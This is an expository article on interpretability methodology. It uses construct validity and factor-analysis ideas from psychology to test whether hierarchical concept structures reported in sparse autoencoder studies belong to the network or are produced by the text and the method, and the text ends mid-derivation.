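# Evidence for concept hierarchies found inside neural networks

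## Latents, factors and construct validity

A concept hierarchy puts general concepts above specific ones, such as animal above bird and bird above owl. Dictionaries and biological taxonomies have this form. Researchers increasingly report finding it inside neural networks, the learned programs behind chatbots and image classifiers. These researchers work in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal states. They typically identify parts of the network's internal state that seem to stand for "animal" and "bird", then show that the two behave as a general and a specific concept should. For instance, the "bird" signal might appear only on texts where the "animal" signal also appears.

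It is hard to establish that a concept hierarchy belongs to the network, because a network contains no list of its concepts to check against. Researchers infer the concepts with statistical methods, which can introduce structure that was never in the data. Psychologists have had the same problem for more than a century with intelligence and personality, which they also infer from patterns in numbers because they cannot observe them directly. Much of what they worked out applies to networks with little change.

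### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a vector of numbers. In Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, the vector has 2,048 numbers, so one can picture it as an arrow in a 2,048-dimensional space. Much interpretability research assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this space, so the further an activation extends along the "bird" direction, the more strongly the network represents birds. The simplest way to find this direction is to take the average activation on texts about birds and subtract the average activation on other texts. The result is called a concept vector.

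A concept vector requires someone to choose the concept beforehand and label examples of it. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a small network that researchers train to rebuild activations as a sum of a few vectors drawn from a large learned set, the dictionary. Each unit of an SAE is a latent. A latent has a strength on every input, usually zero, and a decoder vector of its own. Two equations describe the whole device:

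z = σ(Wa + c)

â = Dz + b

Here a is the activation, with d numbers, and z lists the strengths of the m latents. The first equation is the encoder. It multiplies the activation by a learned matrix W, adds a learned offset c and applies σ, usually a function that turns negative values into zero. The second equation is the decoder. It multiplies each latent's decoder vector, a column of the matrix D, by that latent's strength, then adds up the results and a further offset b to give â, the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts W, c, D and b to keep the following quantity small on average:

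‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity, weighted by λ. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths on each input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey these variants and explain why designers usually fix the length of every decoder vector at one. Without that rule, training could lower the penalty by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the decoder vectors to match, without switching off any latents.

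A toy example shows how the sparsity penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the latents' strengths, can determine which latents describe an activation. Suppose an activation has two dimensions and equals (1.6, 0.8), and the dictionary holds three decoder vectors: (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). Strengths of 1, 1 and 0 rebuild the activation exactly, and so do strengths of 1.6, 0 and 0.8. Both descriptions use two latents, so a limit of two active latents cannot separate them. The strengths add up to 2 in the first description and 2.4 in the second, so training with the penalty favours the first. This preference comes from the penalty and not from the network that produced the activation. Real SAEs learn their decoder vectors from many activations at once, which narrows the choice of descriptions but does not remove it.

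The dictionary is made so large to account for superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by packing them into nearly perpendicular directions. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that SAE-like methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. A latent is a product of the method, and it may or may not capture a feature, which is a property that the model itself supposedly represents. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, therefore calls the columns of D "candidate feature directions". A latent can miss its feature through absorption, for example, in which a general latent stays at zero on inputs where a more specific latent has taken over its content.

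### The factor model beside the SAE

Psychologists' main tool for inferring hidden attributes is factor analysis. It starts from the observation that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and it explains the correlations by a small number of unobserved variables, the factors:

x = Λη + ε

The vector x holds one person's scores on a set of tests, measured from the average. The vector η holds that person's standing on each factor, and Λ is a table of loadings, which are the weights of each factor in each test. The remainder is ε, which the standard model assumes is uncorrelated across tests. If all variables are standardized, and a vocabulary test loads 0.8 on a single factor while an arithmetic test loads 0.7 on it, the model predicts that the two tests have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

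Set beside the decoder equation, a = Dz + b plus an error, the factor model has nearly the same form.

| Factor model | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|
| one person | one token or image |
| x, scores on the tests | a, the numbers in the activation |
| Λ, loadings | D, decoder vectors |
| η, standing on each factor | z, strength of each latent |
| ε, what the factors leave over | a − â, the reconstruction error |

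*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a report on features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, compares neurons to the test scores in a factor model and features to the hidden factors behind those scores. Old disputes about factors therefore bear directly on SAEs. One concerns rotational indeterminacy, the fact that many different sets of factors reproduce the same correlations equally well. Another is whether a general factor affects the tests only through the specific factors, as in a higher-order model, or directly, alongside them, as in a bifactor model.

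The comparison is limited because factor analysts explain many tests with few factors, whereas an SAE has more latents than the activation has dimensions. *Case Study*, an undated assessment of SAE features on the Mechanistic Validity project's website, treats 16,384 as a typical number of latents, which would be eight for every dimension of a Gemma 2B activation. With that many vectors, many different combinations can reconstruct an activation exactly, as in the toy case. The SAE uses its sparsity rule to choose among them, and the basic factor model has no equivalent rule.

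Latent strengths also differ from factor scores. Everyone has a score on every factor, above or below the average, while a latent's strength is never negative and is zero on most inputs. A hierarchy of factors therefore shows up in correlations among scores, while a hierarchy of latents shows up largely in which latents are active together. A common measure of this is coverage, the share of inputs activating the specific latent that also activate the general one.

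Researchers can inspect and alter a neural network far more freely than psychologists can a mind. They can read every activation, delete a direction, run the same sentence again, or train a second network from another random start. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare interpretability with neuroscience, where experimenters can also intervene, and their comparison gives reasons for caution. Information that an analyst can decode from an activation may play no part in what the network does next. And when experimenters disable one component, later components sometimes compensate, so the measured effect reflects both the component's role and the network's response to losing it.

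### Construct validity

The most relevant idea from psychology is construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a measurement as a measure of the thing it is named after. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) introduced it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* for cases where no outside criterion can settle the question. A test of anxiety is one such case because nobody can check it against anxiety itself, whereas an employer can check a test of block-stacking against later job performance.

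Cronbach and Meehl invent a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. This correlation is enough to show that X predicts sweating, but not that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might measure academic aspiration instead. They therefore add more findings to the example. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with loss of intellectual efficiency under painful electric shock and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class, vocational aim and value-orientation are negligible, and these results matter as much as the positive ones because they are evidence against the academic aspiration explanation.

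The example relies on what they call the nomological network, the set of laws that ties a construct to observations and to other constructs. A construct is admissible only if some of these laws involve things one can observe. An investigator who claims that a test measures anxiety derives predictions from the network and keeps the claim for as long as they hold up. The outcome is a matter of degree. If a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16 per cent, of the test's reliable variance is unrelated to creativity. A correlation of 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity suggests that creativity accounts for at least 36 per cent, so its share would lie somewhere between 36 and 84 per cent.

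Two of their remarks apply well to SAEs. An analyst may use factors as a convenient frame for describing data, but anyone who calls them "real dimensions" takes on a "substantial burden of proof". They also describe some tests of empathy that scored a judge on how well he predicted another person's questionnaire answers. The scoring procedure had produced much of what people read as empathy. A mathematical analysis showed that the result depended on several traits of the judge that colour his view of anybody, so it could not be evidence of sensitivity to the particular person he was judging.

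By 1995 the concept had widened. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* treated validity as a property of an interpretation, so the same test can be valid under one interpretation and invalid under another. A measure can fail by leaving out part of the construct or by picking up variance from other constructs or from the method itself. Evidence has to support the favoured interpretation and count against plausible alternatives. One of Messick's six aspects of validity, the structural aspect, concerns whether the way a score is put together matches the structure of the thing measured. This aspect applies to claims that a network's concepts form a hierarchy. If a clustering method returns a tree for any input, getting a tree from it does not show that the concepts form one.

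Naming a latent "animal" and ranking it above a latent named "bird" implies a web of predictions. The "animal" latent should be active on animal passages that weren't used to choose its name, stay at zero on near misses, and be active on nearly all inputs where the "bird" latent is. Something like it should turn up when researchers train a second SAE. Suppressing it should disturb what the model writes about animals in general, while suppressing "bird" should not change what the model writes about fish. *Case Study* sets out a similar list for SAE features as a class and finds that most items on it lack evidence. The usual evidence, that a latent is most active on inputs matching its label, is circular because researchers took the label from those same inputs, and tests on near misses are rare.

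Researchers have recently applied construct validity to language models, mostly to the tests people give them. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4 per cent of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review for the *Annual Review of Psychology*, warns of "measurement phantoms", statistical regularities that researchers mistake for psychological phenomena. For example, a model trained to be agreeable may endorse almost every socially desirable item on a personality questionnaire, so that separate traits collapse into one general factor. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a related problem when a standard factor analysis of benchmark scores across many models gave one dominant factor, which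 looks like general ability but appears to be a stand-in for model size.

It is still an open question which version of construct validity suits machines. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom holds that a measure is valid only if the attribute exists and its variation causes the scores to vary. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, prefers Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network. He thinks Borsboom's standard is too demanding for a capability such as reasoning, because interpretability has so far isolated mechanisms only for narrow things like particular places, objects or addition. But "bird" and "animal" are similarly narrow, so the causal standard seems achievable for them, and it is arguably the right one for a claim that a hierarchy belongs to the model. Schimmack observes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*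 that even in psychology, few researchers test their measures against a nomological network, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Where a hierarchical pattern can come from

A hierarchical pattern found by an analysis may come from the model itself. For example, the network may represent "animal" as a general concept and use it for birds, fish and dogs alike. There is evidence that either the training text or the analysis method can also produce such a pattern.

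The clearest case of a hierarchy that comes from the text is in Nava and Wyart (2026), *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They begin with WordNet, a database that links nouns by the relation "is a kind of", and observe that words close together in it tend to appear near each other in text. They prove that, for an idealised tree, this alone produces a hierarchical arrangement of word vectors, in which the main axes first separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, and then finer ones, such as birds and fish. They found this arrangement in word2vec, a simple technique for building word vectors from co-occurrence, and in the vectors Gemma 2B uses to choose its next word. The geometry in Gemma is real, but since word2vec has it too, it gives no reason to credit Gemma with any mechanism specific to hierarchies.

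In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the two sets of SAEs scored about equally on reconstruction and on automated ratings of how interpretable the latents were. SAEs can therefore get respectable scores even when the model has learned nothing. However, the experiment tested single latents, not hierarchies, and the random networks still received real text, so some of the apparent meaning may have come from the text. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) documents six ways in which interpretability measurements go wrong and return a plausible number instead of an error.

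A hierarchical signature is therefore evidence for the model only to the extent that the text and the method would not have produced it anyway. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let S be the signature, say a coverage above 90 per cent, and H the claim that the hierarchy belongs to the model. Then

odds of H after seeing S = odds of H before × P(S if H is true) / P(S if H is false)

Suppose H starts at a probability of 50 per cent, and S would appear in 95 per cent of analyses if H were true. If text and method alone would produce S in 80 per cent of analyses, the ratio is 0.95/0.80, about 1.19, and the probability of H rises to just 54 per cent. If they would produce it in 5 per cent, the ratio is 19 and the probability rises to 95 per cent. The observed coverage is the same in both cases, but the chance baseline differs. This baseline is the value a statistic takes when the claimed structure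 is absent but everything else is kept, and an analyst has to measure it separately. One control is a network with random weights, which keeps the text and the method but removes the learning. Another is word2vec, which keeps the statistics of the text but removes the language model. Artificial data with no hierarchy can be used to test the method alone.

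## Stating which hierarchy is claimed and what the method builds in

"Hierarchy" has several meanings in this literature, so an analyst has to decide which one to test before measuring a chance baseline. A report that a network places owls under birds may be about when two latents are active, which way two vectors point, the order in which a dictionary rebuilds an activation, or the steps the network takes to compute its output. Each of these patterns can hold without the others. Most methods for finding hierarchies also build at least one of these patterns into their results, whatever the data.

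### What "hierarchy" can mean

The activation claim is that the child is active only when the parent is, so coverage should be close to 100 per cent. Texts on which an "owl" latent is active and the "bird" latent is inactive would refute it, if there were too many to dismiss as noise. "Bird" must also be active on many texts without owls, or the two latents may be copies of one concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) adds further requirements. When both latents are active, the parent should on average be at least as strong as the child, and the two strengths should rise and fall together. An active parent should usually have at least one active child. The child should also be more specific in meaning than the parent, which coverage cannot establish. A failure is stronger evidence against the latents than against the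 network, because absorption can keep the "bird" latent inactive while the network still represents birds.

The vector claim is that the child's vector equals the parent's plus a refinement:

v(owl) = v(bird) + r

No observation could refute this claim as it stands, because one can always define r as the difference between the two vectors. The claim needs a restriction on r, usually that r is perpendicular to v(bird). Every kind of bird then reaches equally far along the bird direction, so finding that owls reach no further along it than fish do would refute the claim. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) defines a general version called conditional orthogonality, in which dictionary vectors from different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular while vectors on the same level may overlap.

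The expected angle between a concept's direction and its parent's depends on which vectors one measures, even within the same network. Suppose the bird direction is (1, 0) and owls add (0, 0.5), so that the activation on an owl text is (1, 0.5). A concept vector for owls, measured against texts without birds, is also (1, 0.5). Its cosine with the bird direction is 0.89, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. In an SAE whose "bird" latent is active on the owl text, the "owl" latent supplies only the remainder, so its decoder vector is (0, 1) and the cosine is 0. If absorption has made the "bird" latent inactive on that text, the "owl" latent supplies the whole activation and the cosine is again 0.89.

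Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, ran into this when they named the latents of an image model by matching decoder vectors to words. A latent for baked potatoes was labeled "Inspiron", a laptop brand. Its decoder vector encoded only what distinguishes baked potatoes from potatoes in general, and adding the parent latent's vector gave a sensible name.

The order claim is that coarse latents rebuild the activation before fine ones do. As a claim about the network, it means that general concepts account for more of the activation than specific ones, so a dictionary with only a few latents would consist of general ones. A small, ordinary SAE full of specific latents would refute it. Generality is easy to confuse with frequency, because a latent reduces the total error roughly in proportion to how often it is active and to the square of its strength. "Comma" is a child of "punctuation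 mark", but commas are far more common in text than birds, so a small dictionary may well have a latent for commas and none for birds.

The computation claim is that the network computes the child concept from the parent, or the parent from the child. It might first identify the subject of a passage as a bird and then as an owl, or it might derive "bird" from the word "owl". If an analyst deletes the bird direction at an early layer and the owl representation still forms later, the network did not need "bird" to get to "owl", unless some other component compensated for the loss. Deleting the owl direction tests the opposite route. All the SAEs described below take activations from one layer of the network at a time, so their structure is not evidence for or against this claim. Some of them have "layers" or "levels" of latents, but these do not correspond to layers of the network.

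A report should also state what relation links child to parent. Wittenmayer and colleagues count both "leatherback turtle" and "turtle shell" as children of "turtle", although a leatherback is a kind of turtle and a shell is part of one. A check against a taxonomy of kinds would count "turtle shell" as an error.

### Graphs drawn after training

The hierarchy in *CFM* comes from an analysis that Wittenmayer and colleagues run after training. They pass images through CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, which divides each image into 196 patches. They then train an SAE with 8,192 latents on the activations of single patches, with 12 latents active per patch on average. For every pair of latents they compute a weighted form of coverage:

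C = (child's total strength on patches where both are active) / (child's total strength on all patches)

The method draws an arrow from parent to child wherever C is at least 0.75. A child can have several parents, so the result is not necessarily a tree.

The weighting can make a large difference. Suppose a child is active on four patches with strengths of 9, 1, 1 and 1, and a candidate parent is active only on the patch where the child's strength is 9. Plain coverage is 25 per cent, but C is 9/12, or 0.75, so the pair qualifies. The rule draws an arrow only when C is at least 0.75, so a high average C across the graph would simply result from the rule. Wittenmayer and colleagues chose this threshold by looking at the resulting hierarchies and taking the lowest value that avoided spurious children, so their examples look sensible partly because of that choice. They report that the same value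 works for other SAEs and datasets, which makes this less worrying.

Grandien and colleagues use the same procedure with a threshold of 0.9 and then prune the graph. They drop latents that are active on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images, top-level latents with fewer than five descendants, and any latent whose children make up 5 per cent or more of the dictionary. They also delete an arrow when a longer path already connects its two ends. These steps make the graph easier to read, but they also affect statistics that a reader might take for discoveries, such as the typical size of a family. The procedure could produce a graph with no arrows, so their existence is a finding of sorts.

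### Nested dictionaries and greedy encoders

The SAE behind the *CFM* graph is a Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced the design because general latents tend to break up or develop gaps as dictionaries grow. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose a series of sizes, each larger than the last. Training then minimises a sum of reconstruction errors:

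‖a − â₁‖² + ‖a − â₂‖² + … + ‖a − âₙ‖²

Here â₁ is the activation rebuilt from only the smallest group of latents, â₂ uses a larger group that includes the smallest, and âₙ uses the whole dictionary. A latent in the smallest group affects every term, while one at the end of the order affects only the last term. Wittenmayer and colleagues use six groups. The smallest has about 65 latents, which have to rebuild every patch as well as they can without the others.

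For example, suppose half of all texts concern owls and have the activation (1, 0.5), and half concern hawks and have (1, −0.5). An ordinary SAE that allows one active latent per text would learn a latent for each bird, reconstruct both activations exactly, and have no latent for birds in general. Suppose instead that a Matryoshka SAE has a single latent in its smallest group. If that latent points along the owl activation, the squared error is 0 on owls and 0.8 on hawks, an average of 0.4. If it points along (1, 0), the error is 0.25 on both. Training therefore favours the general direction and leaves the differences between owls and hawks to later latents. Since the activations are the same in both cases, the training objective determines whether a "bird" latent exists.

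The strength of an ordinary sparsity penalty can have a similar effect. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, analyses idealised data in which k children of one parent are active at once, each with a refinement of size α. Suppose every active latent costs λ. Describing the activation through the children costs kλ. Describing it through the parent alone costs λ, plus an error of kα² for the missing refinements. The parent is cheaper when

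λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With three children and α = 0.5, the switch comes at a penalty of λ = 0.375, so two analysts who set λ to 0.35 and 0.40 would get different kinds of dictionary from the same data.

Matryoshka training directly encourages the order claim. It does not guarantee coverage or identify which early latent is the parent of which later one, so analysts still have to draw a graph. Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that the training also does not make the same latents recur from one run to the next. One variant that Grandien and colleagues test instead nests the number of active latents. The 64 strongest latents on each input have to reconstruct it, then the 128 strongest, and so on. This builds in an order based on strength rather than position in the dictionary.

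Costa and colleagues put the order into the encoder. Their Matching Pursuit SAE, or MP-SAE, picks latents one at a time:

1. Take the activation as the residual, meaning the part not yet explained.
2. Find the decoder vector that has the largest inner product with the residual.
3. Use that inner product as the latent's strength, and subtract the latent's contribution from the residual.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps.

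If d is the unit-length decoder vector of the chosen latent and r is the current residual, the new residual is r − (d·r)d. Its inner product with d is d·r − d·r = 0, so it is perpendicular to d. The squared error falls by (d·r)² at each step, so it never rises. Both facts hold for any activation and any dictionary.

The algorithm makes each residual perpendicular to the last pick, but the picks need not be perpendicular to each other. For example, with the activation (1.5, 1) and the decoder vectors (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), the inner products are 1.5, 1.7 and 1, so the encoder first picks (0.6, 0.8). This leaves a residual of (0.48, −0.36), which is perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8). The next pick is (1, 0), whose cosine with the first pick is 0.6. Costa and colleagues observe that residuals often end up nearly perpendicular to all earlier picks. This is a result of training, and the algorithm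 doesn't guarantee it. The encoder also picks whichever latent fits best at each step, so it need not pick general latents before specific ones.

Grandien and colleagues applied the conditional-activation procedure to an MP-SAE trained on CLIP and got an empty graph. They think this is probably because the step-by-step subtraction makes similar latents less likely to be active together. A method designed around the vector claim can thus remove the pattern that the activation claim predicts.

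### Children that need an active parent

Three designs build parent–child links into the SAE itself. The earliest is H-SAE, which Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. They say that it "bakes in" the hierarchy. A fairly small top-level SAE holds the general latents. Each general latent has its own small autoencoder, called an expert, which runs only when that latent is active and adds a refinement from a low-dimensional space. The design is meant to give "dog" one direction for whether a dog is present and a small space around it for the breeds.

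In the version that Grandien and colleagues train, there are 361 general latents with 16 children each. The hierarchy therefore has 5,776 arrows, two levels and families of exactly 16 before training begins. These figures were identical across three training runs with different random starts, but only because the design fixes them, so the agreement is not evidence of stability. For every image, 32 general latents are active and exactly one child is selected under each, so siblings can never be active together. Despite this built-in structure, the children were no more specific than their parents.

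*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) uses a related design called HiSAE. A top-level encoder keeps its k strongest latents. Each of these passes the input to its own sub-encoder, which keeps a few sub-latents. A sub-latent contributes only when its parent is active. The number of levels is again fixed at two.

Their set-up supplies further structure. They train HiSAE on internal representations from an image classifier that has already learned coarse concepts from labels, so the top of the hierarchy comes from people. They then compare the discovered concepts with a list that assigns each expected concept, such as "apple" or "red apple", to a parent in advance. They exclude any discovered concept without a match scoring above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the remaining concepts should have high scores.

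Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, assign every latent either to a parent or to a root that is always active. If z is a latent's strength as the encoder computes it, and z* is the strength that the SAE actually uses, the rule for a child with a parent is

z*(child) = z(child) if z*(parent) > 0, and 0 otherwise

Under this rule the parent is active on every input where the child is, so coverage is 100 per cent on any data. If someone placed "comma" under "owl", coverage would still be 100 per cent, because the "comma" latent would be inactive on texts without owls. Coverage would also be 100 per cent on activations from a network with random weights. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore 1, and the coverage of a gated SAE shows only that the code works.

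An analyst could instead compute coverage from z(child), the child's raw strength before the gate applies. A high value would be informative because the gate does not guarantee it, but a low value would be ambiguous because training mostly does not correct the raw strength on inputs where the gate is shut.

The number of children each parent has in a Tree SAE also depends on a training rule. Some children permanently stop activating, and the algorithm periodically reassigns them, giving more children to parents with more accumulated reconstruction error. If three parents have errors of 12, 6 and 3 and there are seven children to place, the target is four, two and one, or an error of 3 per child. A parent may therefore have many children because it is often active or badly reconstructed, not because its concept has many kinds.

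Cao and colleagues argue that coverage is not enough to identify a hierarchical pair. They add a reconstruction condition, which requires the decoder vectors of both parent and child to align with a separately measured vector for the child's concept. Training also encourages this alignment, because the parent's level has to reconstruct the activation alone and then together with the child's level. Their count of pairs that meet both conditions therefore measures what they designed the Tree SAE to produce. They acknowledge that some of its pairs still violate the reconstruction condition.

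### Linking dictionaries of growing size

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, train four SAEs together on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Each latent in a larger dictionary is assigned the most similar latent in the next smaller one as its parent, measured by default by the cosine similarity between their encoder vectors. The method then drops the weakest 20 per cent of links, because not every latent need belong to a hierarchy. The three larger dictionaries have 28,672 latents between them, so about 22,900 receive a parent regardless of what the activations contain.

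Training then strengthens the links with a term that penalises the difference between a parent's contribution to the reconstruction and the sum of its children's contributions. The procedure also replaces a parent's contribution with that sum at a rate of 5 per cent, so that the two become interchangeable. It chooses the parents again every 5,000 steps.

This geometry differs from the vector claim. If "bird" contributes (1, 0) on an owl text and its only active child contributes (1, 0.5), the training term penalises the difference, (0, 0.5), which is the refinement that makes the text about owls. In H-SAE, HiSAE and Tree SAE, a parent and its child add up to rebuild the activation, whereas in the linked SAEs the children replace the parent. Two papers can therefore both report a hierarchy of birds and owls but describe incompatible arrangements of vectors.

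Personality researchers use a closely related procedure on questionnaires, which Lewis Goldberg described in 2006 under the name "bass-ackwards" analysis. The analyst first extracts one component, the weighted sum of answers that captures the most variance. The analyst then starts again and extracts two components, then three, and so on, rotating each set to make it easier to interpret. Finally, the analyst correlates respondents' component scores between neighbouring solutions and draws a line wherever the correlation is high. The resulting diagram looks like a tree in which one broad trait splits into narrower ones.

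The method produces much of that tree whatever the questions measure. With principal components and rotations that keep them uncorrelated, a solution with k + 1 components contains everything in the solution with k components and adds one dimension. The k components therefore jointly account for k/(k + 1) of the variance in the next set, on average. Going from four components to five, that share is 80 per cent. Going from one to two, the squares of the top component's correlations with its two children add up to 1, so at least one correlation must be about 0.71 or more in size. Random answers would give the same figures. The data still determine which questions group together, which can be worth knowing. But the lines in the diagram describe how solutions of different sizes relate to each other, and they would appear even if no broad trait existed.

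Linked SAEs do not obey this exact algebra. But two dictionaries that reconstruct the same activations will have something in common, and the nearest-neighbour rule assigns a parent even when the resemblance is slight. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding that when researchers doubled a dictionary's size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represented new concepts. The rest resembled latents in the smaller dictionary.

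Hierarchical clustering is the extreme case because it produces a tree from any data. The usual algorithm starts with each item in its own cluster, then repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until one is left. For 1,000 vectors this takes 999 merges and yields a complete tree, whether they are decoder vectors or random ones. Getting a tree is therefore not evidence of a hierarchy, but an analyst can test how well the tree fits the data. The height at which two items join serves as the distance between them, and the analyst can correlate these distances with the original ones. A poor correlation would count against a hierarchy.

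### Guarantees and tendencies

The table separates what each method guarantees on any data from what its training merely encourages.

| Method | Guaranteed on any data | Encouraged by training | Left to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph from conditional activation | Weighted coverage above the threshold for every arrow | Whatever the underlying SAE encourages | Whether there are any arrows |
| Matryoshka SAE | Groups of fixed sizes, each inside the next | Coarse latents rebuild the activation before fine ones | Coverage, and which latent is whose parent |
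| MP-SAE | Residual perpendicular to the last pick; error never rises | Perpendicular vectors on different levels | Coverage, and whether early picks are general |
| H-SAE | Coverage of 100 per cent; fixed levels and family sizes | Children supply what their parents leave over | Whether children are more specific than parents |
| HiSAE | Coverage of 100 per cent; fixed levels | Children supply what their parents leave over | What the sub-latents stand for |
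| Tree SAE | Coverage of 100 per cent; one parent per child | Parent and child both align with the child's concept | Whether parent and child are related in meaning |
| Linked SAEs | A parent for 80 per cent of latents in the larger dictionaries | A parent's contribution equals the sum of its children's | Coverage, and whether the links make sense |
| Bass-ackwards analysis | Substantial correlations between neighbouring solutions | Nothing further | Which questions group together |
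| Hierarchical clustering | A complete tree | Nothing further | How well the tree fits the distances |

A tendency that training encourages can still fail to appear, so finding it gives some information, but the baseline has to come from the same training applied to activations without a hierarchy. Luo and colleagues instead compare their result with what they get by training the four SAEs separately and linking them by the same rule. They also remove the training term that ties parents to children, and the disagreement between when parents and children are active rises from 21.3 to 29.7 on their measure, so part of the agreement comes from that term. How much of the rest comes from Gemma is unknown, because they did not test the procedure on a network with no hierarchy.

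## Whether the data fix the directions

Factor analysis and SAEs both describe data as a weighted sum of directions. If two sets of directions describe the same data equally well, and only one of them looks like a hierarchy, the data cannot show that the hierarchy exists. Factor analysts have this problem whenever they use two or more factors. SAEs have less of this problem because they require most weights to be zero, but that requirement helps least with parent and child concepts.

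### Rotating the factors

Take the factor model, x = Λη + ε, and let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a space without changing any lengths or angles, so that QQᵀ is the identity matrix. Then

Λη = ΛQQᵀη = (ΛQ)(Qᵀη)

ΛQ is a new table of loadings and Qᵀη a new set of factors, and together they give every person the same scores as before. If the old factors were uncorrelated and had a variance of one, so do the new ones. The predicted covariances are also the same. Sturma, in *Matching-Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis*, writes this as

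(ΛQ)(QᵀΛᵀ) + Ω = ΛΛᵀ + Ω

where Ω contains the error variances.

Suppose four standardized tests measure vocabulary, reading, map-reading and mental rotation. The two verbal tests load 0.8 on a verbal factor and 0 on a spatial factor, and the two spatial tests load 0 on the verbal factor and 0.8 on the spatial factor. Turning the factors by 45 degrees replaces them with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. All four tests now load 0.8/√2, or 0.57, on the sum. The verbal tests load +0.57 on the difference, and the spatial tests load −0.57.

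The covariance of vocabulary and reading was 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and is now 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64. The covariance of vocabulary and map-reading was 0 and is now 0.32 − 0.32 = 0. The first solution describes two unrelated abilities, while the second looks like a general ability with a verbal–spatial split beneath it. Because both solutions give the same covariances, testing more people could not decide between them.

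A psychologist might object that a general ability should make all four tests correlate, and here the verbal tests do not correlate with the spatial ones. But the problem remains when they do. Suppose the correlation is 0.65 within each pair and 0.33 between pairs. All three of these solutions reproduce those figures:

| | Two separate factors | General factor and a split | General factor and one factor per pair |
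|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal tests | 0.78 and 0.21 | 0.70 and +0.40 | 0.57, 0.57 and 0 |
| Spatial tests | 0.21 and 0.78 | 0.70 and −0.40 | 0.57, 0 and 0.57 |

The three-factor solution is also a rotation of the others if we add to each of them a factor on which every test has a loading of zero.

### Conventions for choosing a rotation

Psychologists choose among rotations by convention. The best-known convention is simple structure, which the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in the 1930s. It favours the rotation in which each test loads on few factors and most loadings are close to zero, because a given test should not draw on every ability.

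Varimax, a common automatic method, finds the rotation that makes the squared loadings on each factor vary as much as possible. In the example with loadings of 0.8, the squared loadings on the verbal factor are 0.64, 0.64, 0 and 0, with a variance of 0.10. After the 45-degree turn they are all 0.32, with a variance of zero. Varimax therefore returns the two separate abilities. It would disfavor any factor on which all tests load equally, as they do on a general factor.

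Bifactor rotation lets every test load on one factor and applies the simple-structure criterion only to the others, so it tends to produce solutions like the last one in the table. An analyst working from the same correlations is therefore likely to report a flat structure after varimax but a general factor after bifactor rotation.

Zeros can do more than guide a convention if the analyst knows where they are. Sturma gives an example with data on population, schooling, employment, services and house values. One factor affects everything except schooling, and a second affects only schooling, services and house values. Population and employment therefore depend on the first factor alone, and the loading of population on it follows from three covariances:

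λ² = cov(population, employment) × cov(population, services) / cov(employment, services)

If these covariances were 0.72, 0.36 and 0.32, λ² would be 0.81 and the loading would be 0.9 or −0.9, with only the sign undetermined. However, which loadings are zero is an assumption, and even exact zeros are often not enough to determine the other loadings up to sign. Sturma counted 562 patterns, with at most seven measurements and three factors, whose zeros can be arranged in a triangle that rules out rotation once the error variances are known. Only 174 of them determine the loadings up to sign for almost all values, because in the others the covariances do not determine the error variances.

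### Fixed loadings and unfixed scores

Even when the loadings are known exactly, the data don't determine the factor scores. Each person has one unknown score per factor and one unknown error per test, but only one observed score per test, so there are more unknowns than observations. This problem is separate from rotation and exists even with a single factor.

Take one factor and n tests that all load λ on it. The share of the factor's variance that the tests can predict is

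ρ² = nλ² / (1 + (n − 1)λ²)

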